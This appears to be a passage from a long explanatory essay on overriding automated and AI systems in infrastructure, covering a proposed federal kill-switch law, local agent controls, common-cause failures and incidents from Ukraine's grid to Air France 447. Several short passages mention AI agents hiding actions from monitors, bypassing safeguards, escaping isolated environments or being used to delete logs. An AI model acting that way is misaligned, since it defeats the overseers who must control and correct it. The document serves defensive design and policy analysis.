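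### What else stops when the model stops

AI services share suppliers, so a central shutdown order can do a lot of damage in places that had no problem. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that work built around a model "could be disrupted overnight". Derek Bambauer, a colleague of Nguyen's, told USA Today that a shutdown might also turn off AI that is defending networks, possibly during the attack that prompted the order.

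Whether a general stop is worthwhile depends on the fallbacks. Suppose *n* towns use the same model. Let *f* be the chance that a town's fallback fails when the model stops, and *q* the chance that the model, if left running, harms a town before the local operator disconnects it. Let *H* be the harm to a town in either case, and *D* the harm that the running model would do to outsiders. Stopping the model everywhere does more good than harm when

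*n* × *q* × *H* + *D* > *n* × *f* × *H*

Suppose 500 towns use the model, each failure costs $5 million, and 2 per cent of fallbacks fail. Shutting it down everywhere then causes about ten failures, costing $50 million. If the model has a fault that would cause a failure in only one town, leaving it on costs the towns $5 million. A shutdown order is justified only if it prevents more than $45 million of harm to outsiders. Without such harm, it would be better to warn all 500 operators and let them decide.

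Now suppose the towns get half an hour's notice, so operators can switch to conventional control, check their settings and call in colleagues. If this cuts the failure rate to 0.5 per cent, the stop costs $12.5 million and is worthwhile if it saves outsiders more than $7.5 million. But the notice also gives a model that is attacking somebody another half hour to do it. It may be better to cut off the attacking accounts immediately and give everyone else the half hour, which the power to suspend particular accounts would allow.

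The formula treats the ten failures as separate, but they would probably make each other worse. A town whose water treatment fails can usually borrow tankers and staff from its neighbours, but neighbours whose treatment fails on the same night have none to lend.

In this example, an incident that had already done $100 million of damage and was still going on would easily justify a stop. A single incident of a model hiding an action from a monitor might not, though the bill treats both as covered incidents. The proportionality requirement would have to be the main way to distinguish them.

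Many organisations seem poorly prepared to stop AI on their own. A survey by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, found that 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals worked in organisations with no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60 per cent. The company sells security products and so benefits from alarming figures, but even a much lower number would help the supporters' case, because somebody else may have to stop an agent that its operator can't.

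### The switch as a target and as a weapon

A central switch gives attackers another target. The Indian Express reports worries that hackers could take over a software switch, as people have long feared with built-in access to phones. An attacker who couldn't break into 500 water works separately could forge one order and remove the AI from all of them. This would be a nuisance if the towns had good fallbacks, but it could cause 500 emergencies if they had scrapped them.

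Some experts have suggested putting the switch into the chips that run AI models, because a company or country that ignored an order would still need the chips. Nvidia, which makes most of them, argued against this in an August 2025 blog post, "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a control hard-wired into a chip creates a single point of failure, which hackers and hostile governments would look for. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American scheme to build government access into encrypted telephones, in which researchers soon found flaws. He also rejected the comparison with phones that their owners can erase remotely, because the owner chooses and controls that feature.

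Nvidia wants to sell chips abroad, and foreign buyers don't want chips that the US government can disable. The post appeared days after Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in one of its products. But the engineering argument doesn't depend on Nvidia's motive. A company can correct flawed software with an update, whereas a flaw in the circuits stays until somebody replaces the chip. A chip also can't detect what it is being used for, so a switch that stopped a rogue agent could also stop a hospital's scans on the same machine. Reber's argument is less persuasive against a documented switch held by the data centre's owner, who can already cut the power.

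Governments can also misuse a switch. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that officials were "very unlikely" to be able to use the Kill Switch Act in time to stop a cyber-attack. He thought it "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He also warned that companies would treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing on safety. Vermeer shares the concern about speed. He said that using a kill switch requires quick action and good evidence, and that both are harder for a government official than for the people running the model.

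An American switch gives other countries another reason to worry. After the June restrictions, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to push back against talk of an American technology "kill switch", according to Reuters, as cited in Congressman Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026). A statute giving the American government such a switch would make that harder. Bambauer thinks it could make foreign competitors' AI more attractive. A European town that wanted to keep its model might well choose one that no American official could stop.

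Lieu has a reasonable answer to part of this. The American government used its power over Fable 5 without any AI statute, and his bill would at least require an incident, proportionate action, a report to Congress and a chance to go to court. But the bill amends the Homeland Security Act and leaves export law as it is, so a Secretary who couldn't meet the new requirements could still ask the Commerce Department for another letter. To restrain the government, Congress would also have to limit the powers the government already has.

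### Many small switches

Opponents of a central switch would instead give each organisation control over its own agents. The TechRadar article argues that an organisation should be able to withdraw an agent's passwords and its access to one system without stopping everything else. The article also says the organisation should keep an accurate map of the models and outside services it depends on.

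Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice along these lines on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency asks organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they deploy it. Each agent should have its own identity, and credentials that cover only its task and expire quickly. Its network should block every connection not specifically allowed. A named person should be responsible for the agent, and staff should be able to halt it at once, including by cutting its link to the model. The NCSC also warns against relying only on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because they may be bypassed and may be too weak for riskier uses. It adds that an agent may find weaknesses in the technical controls around it and escape its isolated environment.

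The Australian Signals Directorate wrote more detailed guidance with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They recommend keeping a register of approved agents and denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't on it. They also say agents should stop and ask a person when uncertain, and shouldn't be able to extend their own permissions or write to the logs of their own actions. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

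One of the agencies' examples shows why narrow permissions matter. An agent that installs software updates has broad access to a company's files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission to delete the logs, even though the insider does not. Removing that permission from the agent would have prevented the problem, and shutting down the model everywhere would be a disproportionate response.

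Suppose an intruder at the water works copies the AI's credential to another computer on the control network, one that the red button's relay can't disconnect. If the credential lasts a year, the copy may work for months. If it lasts 15 minutes, and the works renews it only for the registered machine, the intruder can write at most three more doses at the usual five-minute interval. The PLC allows a change of only 0.1 milligrams per litre each time, so the intruder could raise the setpoint from 1.0 to at most 1.3. The PLC would also have to enforce the interval, or the intruder could write three doses in a second and keep going.

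Short-lived credentials are better suited to the AI's access than to the operator's. If the server that renews them fails, the AI loses access and the plant goes back to conventional control, which does little harm. But the operator's emergency access shouldn't depend on the same server.

Local control also deals with Nguyen's replacement actor. An agent at the works uses the works' credentials whichever model it runs on, so cancelling those credentials stops the agent from giving orders even if its harness has switched from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one. The operator doesn't need to know which model is involved or get help from either company.

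But the advice is voluntary, and small organisations may lack the staff to follow it. It is also meant for modest uses of AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would rule out letting a language-model agent set a town's chlorine dose, even at a waterworks that followed all their other advice.

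Supporters of a state power can accept all of this and still object that the town's controls stop only the town's own agent. The controls may keep out an attacker's agent for a while, but they can't turn it off, and it can move on to a town with weaker controls. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that endorsed the Kill Switch Act, said that advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch", according to MacKenzie, who writes for the group. The off-switch part of the bill is easier to defend than the government's power to give orders, because a company that can stop its model cleanly, one account at a time, is safer whoever decides to stop it.

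If Congress gives an official the power, it could reduce the danger to infrastructure with a few changes to the text. The emergency-order clause could repeat the duty to consider critical infrastructure, and require notice to plants before a general stop unless waiting would be more dangerous. An order could expire after 20 days, as in Australia, unless someone outside the Secretary's department agreed to renew it. A town that lost its model could have the right to ask for it back.

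## Does the override still work when the network or the controller has failed?

An order to override the automated system at the water works has to reach the pumps, whether it comes from the duty operator, three of five key holders, the supplier or a cabinet secretary. People usually want to overrule an automated system because something has gone wrong, and sometimes the fault is in the network that would carry the order or in the controller that would act on it.

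### How one fault disables the backup too

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several parts meant to back each other up. The cause can be a shared cable, power supply or password, as well as the shared programming errors that worry nuclear regulators.

Suppose the water works saved on wiring by buying a cheaper stop button than the one with its own relay. The cheaper button sends a command over the plant network for the PLC to ignore the AI. The AI's setpoints and the PLC's alarms use the same network, and all three pass through one network switch, a device that directs data between machines. The engineers' drawing shows the AI, the stop button and the alarm as separate items, but if the switch fails, the button does nothing and the operator receives no alarm explaining why.

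The works would cope fairly well with a network failure. The failure would block the AI's setpoints as well as the operator's override, so the heartbeat timer would run out and the PLC would load its stored defaults without needing the network.

A congested network could be worse than a failed one. Suppose a faulty device floods the switch with traffic, and only one message in ten gets through. The AI's software resends each setpoint until the PLC acknowledges it, so the timer never runs out and the AI keeps control, but the button sends only one message per press. Even if the operator presses it ten times, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of the messages arrives, and she may well give up sooner.

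Ordinary testing tends to miss this. Let *p* be the chance that the button fails on a normal day, and *c* the share of emergencies that begin with a failure of the network it uses. The chance that it fails in an emergency is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*

If *p*, the chance that the button fails in a single test, is one in a thousand, an engineer who tests it every day for a year has about a 70 per cent chance of never seeing it fail. But if a fifth of emergencies begin with a network failure, the button will fail in just over 20 per cent of all emergencies. A second button on the same network would hardly change that figure. A button with its own wire would cut it to about 1.1 per cent, assuming that one emergency in a hundred also damages the wire, perhaps by flooding its duct.

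### Control rooms without working screens

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Kim Zetter's 2016 account in *Wired* describes an operator who watched the cursor move across his screen by itself. He was then logged out, and his password no longer worked.

The operators lost their screens, and ICS-CERT, the American government's response team for industrial control systems, found from interviews with the companies' staff that the intruders had also damaged the devices linking the control rooms to the substations. Regaining access to the computers would therefore not have been enough to close the breakers remotely. A joint analysis by E-ISAC, the power industry's information-sharing centre, and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, added that a flood of calls had tied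 up a telephone line that customers used to report outages.

The breakers still worked, and a person on site could close them. Crews drove to the substations and restored power within about six hours. The companies then ran with reduced automation for months because replacing the damaged equipment took far longer.

This recovery depended on having enough people. One of the companies lost about 30 substations. If each visit takes a crew an hour, including the drive, ten crews can restore them all in three hours, while three crews need ten hours. Zetter noted that many American grid control systems lack the manual backup that the Ukrainian crews used, so a more modern grid might have taken longer to recover.

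An operator can also lose the ability to monitor a process while still being able to control it. On a personal blog, Hammer describes an American gas company whose control-room screens stopped working in February 2020 after a ransomware infection. Ransomware encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. The controllers kept working, and CISA said the company never lost control. The company still shut its pipeline for about two days because its staff could no longer monitor it.

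### The key switch on a Saudi safety system

In 2017, intruders used malware called Triton to get into the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were the plant's last automatic protection, and the staff could have lost it without knowing.

According to Mandiant, the security company that investigated, the attackers were trying to reprogram the controllers and probably shut the plant down by accident. Each controller ran its program on several processors and compared them, like the voting sensors at the water works. When the comparison failed, the controllers moved the plant to its safe state. The operators lost production, but the fail-safe design worked. Mandiant's account doesn't include how long the plant stayed shut. E&E News later reported that an earlier shutdown, in June of that year, had looked to staff like an ordinary fault.

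The Schneider Electric controllers had a physical key switch on the front. A controller is supposed to reject changes to its program when the key is set to RUN and accept them when it is set to PROGRAM. Mandiant found that someone had left the key in PROGRAM. Engineers do this at many plants, presumably so they can make changes without walking to the cabinet.

Schneider advised turning the key back after every change and having the control room sound an alarm whenever a controller is in PROGRAM. The alarm helps because somebody walking past could easily miss a key in the wrong position. The American government's analysis also found that the malicious code, once in place, could accept further changes whatever the key's position. If the controller's own software interprets the key, the key protects that software only until it is compromised. A selector switch that only sends a signal to the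 PLC has the same weakness.

### Plants that worked and offices that didn't

Norsk Hydro, the Norwegian aluminium company, lost much of its office network to ransomware on 19 March 2019. It isolated its plants from one another and shut down its worldwide network to stop the infection from spreading. That day it reported that its power stations were running normally and its smelters with more manual work than usual.

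The division that presses aluminium into shapes for customers had more trouble, and several of its plants stopped. A week later, most of the division was running at 70 to 80 per cent of normal, but its building-products unit was still almost at a standstill. Hydro estimated the cost for the first half of 2019 at 550 to 650 million kroner. The BBC reported that retired workers came back to help colleagues run some production lines the old way, while many had to stop.

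The difference between the divisions seems to have come partly from how much information each needed. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, but staff at a pressing plant need to know which shape to make, in which alloy and for whom, and Hydro kept those details on computers it could no longer use. The water works would similarly need its dosing chart, its valve map and the phone numbers of the people who know how to use them. If these exist only on the SCADA server, a working handwheel may be of little use, so the works should keep a printed copy of each.

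### Repair tools that needed the broken network

Routine maintenance, not an attack, caused Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021. Santosh Janardhan, the company's head of infrastructure, explained in *More details about the October 4 outage* that engineers had issued a command that disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another. An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.

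The company's address servers, which tell other computers where to find Facebook, were programmed to withdraw from the internet if they couldn't reach the data centres. They did so even though they were still working. Engineers then lost many of their internal tools, which needed the same addresses. They also lost the separate network that Facebook kept for repairs. *The New York Times* reported that some employees couldn't enter buildings because their electronic badges had stopped working.

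The machines in the data centres were still running, and engineers could repair them in person. But Facebook had designed the buildings to be hard to enter and the equipment to be hard to alter even on site, so the engineers needed extra time to start work. They also had to bring services back gradually, because a sudden rise in electricity use could have damaged the power supply. The outage lasted about six hours, as long as the hill tank could supply the invented town.

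Janardhan thought the tradeoff was worthwhile because the strict security protects Facebook every day and slows recovery only in a rare event. That may be right for a social network, but a water works could reasonably fit its pump house door with a mechanical lock that works without power and leave a key with somebody who lives nearby.

### Backup lines that failed with the main ones

Air traffic controllers can't steer an aircraft, so they depend on radar to see it and radio to direct its pilot. On 13 November 2026, controllers at 17 of the 22 American centres that handle high-altitude traffic began losing both intermittently. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* reports that the problem sometimes affected both their primary and backup lines.

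The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. until 8:15 p.m. According to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, some radio frequencies and radar feeds worked throughout the failure, and controllers used them to guide nearly 3,500 aircraft to safe landings. Controllers therefore kept some control, though it was unreliable. The most important fallback was stopping departures, which left them fewer aircraft to manage with the equipment that still worked.

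FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that a contractor's technician was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, without knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault. When the technician forced the installation through, the new router sent a flood of messages over a backup copper line and overwhelmed older equipment elsewhere. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* describes this as a preliminary analysis that the agency was still evaluating. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. On 2 December the transportation secretary asked for an independent investigation, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

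Either account describes a common-cause failure. The backup line carried messages as intended, which allowed the fault to spread. L3Harris had already installed the same kind of router at least 68 times without the flaw appearing.

Dallas's two main airports had a five-hour ground stop in September 2025. American Airlines attributed it to two cut fibre-optic cables, one on the primary data path and one on the secondary, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. The FAA said L3Harris had failed to make sure the redundant parts of the system worked properly. The airports could still release flights without the usual system, but only extremely slowly.

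### Water stations run by hand

The closest real case to the invented town is Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. In November 2023, a controller at a station that pumps water to two townships displayed a message that it had been hacked. Staff disconnected the controller and ran the station by hand. They lost automatic control, but the pumps still worked and, according to Hammer, nobody poisoned the water. The federal advisory that followed covered at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make, but didn't record how long staff at Aliquippa ran the station by hand.

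Attackers did the same kind of thing on a larger scale in July 2026, targeting over 100 US water systems, according to CISA (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*, 2026). In MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*, CISA describes operators locked out of their PLCs, controllers cut off from their networks, boil-water notices, and utilities that had to operate manually for sustained periods. The FBI reported pressure losses and some flooding.

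More than 30 of the affected systems were in Minnesota. SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns* reports that the attacks locked out operators there while water delivery continued normally. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) adds that one Minnesota treatment plant went offline for a few hours. Manual operation and stored water seem to have kept most residents supplied, but the accounts don't show how much each contributed. A town with a full tank may have needed little skill from its staff for the first few hours.

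Mondaq also describes related cases in which attackers altered what operators saw on their screens and disabled alarms and shutdown logic without warning. An operator then has no reason to take manual control, because everything looks normal. At the water works, she would discover the attack only from the hand-held test kit or a mechanical pressure gauge on the pipe.

A local switch can still block a remote command. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published a laboratory study in October 2026 in which AI models reached all eight of their attack goals. In one test, however, a local-control setting prevented a remote motor start, according to Infocom (2026).

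### Building a route that survives

Engineers usually start by listing what each means of override needs to work. At the water works, assuming no generator is running, the list might look like this.

| Means of override | Network fails | PLC fails | Mains power fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint typed in the control room | Doesn't work | Doesn't work | Doesn't work |
| Stop button on the plant network | Doesn't work | Doesn't work | Doesn't work |
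| Stop button with its own wire and relay | Disconnects the AI | Disconnects the AI, but defaults don't load | The AI disconnects by itself |
| Manual dial wired past the PLC | Works | Works | The pump has no power |
| Handwheel on a valve | Works | Works | Works |

The overrides in the first two rows fail in exactly the same circumstances, though an inspector with a checklist could count them as two separate safeguards. The handwheel works in every failure listed in the table, but it can only open or close a valve, and someone has to reach it. A standby generator would keep the manual dial working when the power fails. It should have its own fuel and a starter battery that somebody checks, and it should be able to start without a signal from the PLC.

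For alarms and remote commands, the works needs two communication lines that don't fail together. Buying them from two companies isn't enough if both run their cables through the same trench. The engineers could ask each company for a map of its route, or pair a cable with a radio link that has its own battery. They also have to keep faults on one line from spreading to the other, and the FAA's experience suggests this is a separate task. A simple way is to limit the backup to a few short messages, such as "low chlorine" and "stop the AI", sent through equipment that blocks everything else.

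Simple non-digital devices don't depend on the network. In Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, attackers gained access to a water system's control screen and a storage tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes, according to Hammer. A float valve, which closes as the water lifts a ball, can shut off the supply to a full tank whatever the screen or controller does. It has no password to steal or software to update, but it can stick, and someone has to climb up to check it.

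Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre for nuclear power and energy security, has helped turn this approach into a method called cyber-informed engineering. Plant designers using this method consider digital attack and failure from the start, alongside corrosion and power cuts, and limit the damage through the physical design as well as through security software. The Department of Energy published a national strategy for it in 2022.

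In a more detailed version from the same laboratory, staff start by choosing an event that the organisation couldn't tolerate. They trace all the equipment and people involved, work out how somebody could cause the event, and then change the plant to make it impossible or much less harmful. At the water works, one such event is a burst main after the big pumps stop suddenly. A password makes it harder for an intruder to stop the pumps, while a surge vessel, a tank of compressed air connected to the main, absorbs the pressure wave whether the cause is an intruder, a power cut, a bad AI command or an operator's mistake.

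The method works best where there is a simple physical limit. A valve can open when pressure gets too high, but no spring or float can detect too little chlorine in the water. For that, the town still needs a sensor or a person with a test kit, preferably both.

American legislators drew a similar lesson from the Ukrainian crews. In December 2019, Congress passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act as part of a defence law. The Act set up a programme at the national laboratories to study replacing or isolating the grid's most vulnerable digital parts, including with analogue devices and manual controls. It didn't require any utility to install these devices or controls.

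### Rehearsing isolation

Isolation means cutting a plant off from outside networks while keeping it running, and it's often the right first step after an attack. The water works can practise isolation on the day it unplugs its outside connections to test how much it depends on its supplier.

To rehearse a failure, the staff might choose a quiet weekday with a full hill tank, take control away from the AI and run the system on stored defaults for several hours. They then switch off the SCADA screens for an hour, read the gauges by hand and keep in touch by radio. They list whatever fails, and somebody has to fix it before the next rehearsal. The staff reconnect one link at a time so that, if trouble returns, they know which link caused it.

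Operators can disconnect only the links they know about. CISA warned that the July attacks had reached PLCs through cellular modems that staff, suppliers or contractors had installed without documenting them. Operators therefore have to search for such connections before an attack. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos told SC Media that finding every exposed device and checking every controller could take days or weeks, while defenders in an attack like Minnesota's might have only hours.

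Operators who have lost access to a PLC also need a clean copy of its program to load into a replacement. CISA recommends keeping verified backups for this purpose. If the only copy is on the same network as the PLC, an intruder could damage both, so operators should keep a copy offline and occasionally load it onto a spare controller to check that it runs.

Rehearsals mainly prepare people for the failures they cover. Facebook regularly practised for major outages by taking a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, and Janardhan credited these drills with helping its engineers restart everything safely. But it had never practised losing the whole network between its data centres. The water works could vary its exercise, for instance by having an engineer from a neighbouring town choose which part "fails" without telling the operators in advance.

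### What it costs to keep a plant workable by hand

Automation saves money partly by reducing on-site staff. Hammer writes that remote connections let two people run a plant that used to need six. An owner who keeps all six may see little point in paying for automation.

Suppose the water works considers adding a second operator on every shift. One employee works about 1,700 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so filling the post around the clock takes a little over five people. At $80,000 each, they cost about $410,000 a year. If a failure would cost the town $5 million and a second operator would always prevent it, the post pays for itself only if such a failure would otherwise happen more than once in about twelve years.

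It is cheaper to rehearse with the existing staff and maintain the simple equipment. If eight employees each spend one day a quarter on rehearsals, that takes 32 working days a year and costs $12,800 at $400 a day. Another $7,000 for the second communication line, radios and handwheel maintenance brings the total to about $20,000 a year. That would be worthwhile if it reliably prevented a $5 million failure that would otherwise happen even once in 250 years.

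That $20,000 is two thirds of the $30,000 a year that the AI saves the hypothetical town in electricity. Some of the $20,000 would be worth spending even without the AI, since networks and PLCs can fail with or without it. But a manager who reports the whole $30,000 as profit leaves out the cost of staying able to operate without the AI, and may be tempted to cancel the rehearsals to make the figure true. The staff's loss of practice wouldn't show in the accounts until someone needed to use the handwheel.

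Manual equipment has risks of its own. A vandal can turn a handwheel as easily as the duty operator can, and a dial wired past the PLC also bypasses the PLC's protective limits. Locks and the separate safety system reduce these risks, but they also need maintenance. A small utility with little money might benefit more from first taking its controllers off the public internet, which could have prevented many of the July lock-outs. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) reports that the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency recommend both disconnecting exposed controllers and keeping the ability to operate manually.

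The water works can operate with a small staff because the hill tank gives an on-call employee time to drive in. Even a well-rehearsed employee can't respond in time when a process becomes dangerous in seconds, so the backup for such a process has to be a second automatic controller that is simple enough to test thoroughly and built differently from the first.

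## Can people take over in time?

A person who takes over from an automated system has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and do it, and then the equipment needs time to respond. If she needs another key holder's agreement, reaching him takes more time. All of this has to happen between the start of the fault and the harm it causes. That interval can be less than two seconds on a power grid, while a water tank may allow half an hour.

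### Seconds on a grid, half an hour in a tank

European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles of alternating current a second. Large generators spin in step with the current, and their spinning mass stores energy. When generation drops below demand, this stored energy makes up the difference, so the generators slow down and the frequency falls.

Suppose an invented grid is running at full capacity and loses 10 per cent of its generation. Its inertia constant is 4 seconds, meaning that the spinning machines hold as much energy as the grid generates in 4 seconds at full power. The frequency first falls at a rate of

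*f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2 × *H*) = 50 × 0.1 / (2 × 4) = 0.625 Hz a second

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* the share of generation lost and *H* the inertia constant. The 2 is there because stored energy depends on the square of the speed. A shortfall of 10 per cent drains a four-second store by 2.5 per cent each second, and a machine that loses 2.5 per cent of its energy loses about half that share of its speed. That is 1.25 per cent of 50 Hz, or 0.625.

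If that rate held, the frequency would fall 1 Hz in 1.6 seconds. After a fall of that size, automatic equipment on the Spanish grid starts cutting off customers, according to the government's Comité de análisis 28A. The formula assumes that the other plants don't raise their output, that demand stays the same, that the whole grid slows together and that the lost plants take no spinning mass with them. In practice the other plants would start raising their output within seconds, but the loss of spinning mass would make the frequency fall faster at first.

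An inertia constant of four seconds may be too high. Researchers at Comillas, a university in Madrid, studied the blackout of April 2025 and calculated constants of 1.3 seconds for southern Spain and 1.84 for the centre, below the recommended 2. These regional figures don't describe the whole grid, because neighbouring regions help to hold the frequency up. With a constant of 2 seconds, the invented grid would lose 1 Hz in 0.8 seconds.

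Faster advice wouldn't help either. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines in under three seconds and leaves the final decision to the operator. That is quick enough for an overloaded line. But on the invented grid, the frequency could fall by almost 1.9 Hz before the operator had read the first suggestion, so only a response that engineers have set in advance can act soon enough.

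The water works has much longer. Suppose that at three in the morning the AI leaves the main pumps sending 120 litres a second up to the hill tank while the sleeping town draws 20. An alarm sounds when the tank has room for another 180 cubic metres. The time until it overflows is

*t* = *V* / (*Q*ᵢₙ − *Q*ₒᵤₜ) = 180 / (0.12 − 0.02) = 1,800 seconds

or 30 minutes. Here *V* is the room left in the tank in cubic metres, and the two *Q*s are the flows in and out in cubic metres a second. The sum assumes that both flows stay constant and that the alarm is right about the level.

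An operator in the control room might notice the alarm within a minute, spend eight minutes checking that it is real and finding the cause, and take another four to decide and slow the pumps. The tank overflows 30 minutes after the alarm, so she has 17 minutes to spare. If nobody is on shift and the on-call employee lives 25 minutes away, he needs 38 minutes and the tank overflows. The works can fix this without hiring anybody by setting the alarm to sound earlier, when the tank still has 300 cubic metres of room, which would give him 50 minutes.

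### Bainbridge's ironies

These calculations hold only if the operator knows what to do when she gets there. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation tends to erode this knowledge. Designers automate the tasks they can, often because they regard people as unreliable, and leave the operator to handle abnormal conditions. These are the hardest part of the job, and she now faces them with less practice.

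An operator who rarely runs the process by hand loses manual skill. She overcorrects a valve and has to adjust it again, where a practised operator would change it by about the right amount and wait. She also loses knowledge, because people recall most easily what they use often, and an operator who never doses chlorine by hand stops learning how the water responds. Finally, she loses track of what the process is doing at the moment. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone called to a fault without warning cannot do.

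The problem may go unnoticed at a plant for years, because older staff learned the work before the automation arrived and can still do it. Their successors won't have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need a person least often, may need the most spending on training. That spending is hard to justify to a manager who bought the system to save on staff.

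Her argument doesn't imply that people are the weak part of the system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which extends her argument to the design of work in general, objects to treating variation in how people work as a fault to be removed through training or engineering. Training, procedures and automation all depend on people adapting when circumstances don't match the plan.

### Air France 447

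Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in the early hours of 1 June 2009. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, recovered the flight recorders from the seabed two years later and set out what happened second by second.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and then so did the system that controls engine thrust. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the flight computers switched to a mode with fewer protections. The co-pilot on the right said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague said they had lost the speeds. The colleague read out the fault messages in no clear order, saw they were climbing and asked several times for a descent.

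The left-hand display showed a false speed for only 29 seconds. By 2:10:49 the pilot had the roll under control and the nose only slightly raised, and the crew might still have flown on. Two seconds later the stall warning began sounding continuously. The pilot set the engines to full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall.

The captain came back to the cockpit at about 2:11:42, 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute and the angle of attack was above 40 degrees. The measured speeds had become invalid, which silenced the stall warning. When the pilot later did the right thing and pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. The crash killed everyone on board, and the recording ends at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds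 after the autopilot disconnected.

The crew of flight 447 took control at once and named the problem within 11 seconds. The automation had worked against the pilots on Qantas 72 and the two 737 MAX flights, but here it left them with an aircraft they could fly. The crew didn't understand their situation, however. BEA's *Final Report* (2012) lists two such failures among the causes: the crew never connected the missing airspeed with the procedure for it, and they recognised too late how far the aircraft had left its path.

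This fits Bainbridge's account fairly well. The three pilots had more than 20,000 flying hours between them, but watching an autopilot in cruise isn't practice at flying by hand at that height. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* lists the lack of training in hand-flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed among the main findings. The captain had covered both subjects in one simulator session in 1997.

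Both co-pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, which suggests that training may not be enough. Pilots generally know what is coming in a scheduled exercise, but over the Atlantic these pilots had to recognise the fault among other alarms, at night and in turbulence. We can't tell from one accident how much lack of practice and misleading instruments each contributed. Changing the airspeed probes was also a simpler remedy. Airbus and Air France knew that the probes could ice up and had begun changing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

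### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, affecting more than 50 million people. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), written for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid companies, describes it as the first blackout of its kind because it was caused by excessively high voltage. None of the causes the panel lists involves AI, but the operators had to respond to a fast failure with manual controls.

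Voltage on an alternating-current grid rises when equipment produces reactive power and falls when equipment absorbs it. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a lightly loaded power line produces more reactive power than it absorbs. Spanish operators could lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but a person had to switch them.

At 12:03, half an hour before the collapse, power started swinging back and forth across the grid, and the voltage swung with it. According to the Spanish committee's report, operators called their French counterparts at 12:04 to reduce exports, and by 12:08 they had connected five extra lines to steady the grid. When a second set of swings began at 12:19, they cut exports again and connected two more lines. They also disconnected eight reactors between 12:04 and 12:24 because the swings had pulled the voltage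 low in places.

These measures stopped the swings, as the protocol with France intended. They also left less power flowing on each line, which made the voltage climb from 12:22. The operators started reconnecting reactors at 12:26 and had five back by 12:28. By 12:30 the voltage was falling again and was well within its limits, so an observer would probably have thought the operators were coping.

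| Time | Seconds since 12:32:00 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | Voltage begins to rise across Spain |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 77 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | 79 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
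| 12:33:20.6 | 80.6 | Frequency passes 49 Hz and the first customers lose power automatically |
| 12:33:22.0 | 82.0 | Frequency passes 48 Hz, the last step of the automatic cuts |
| 12:33:29.7 | 89.7 | The last generator disconnects and the voltage is zero |

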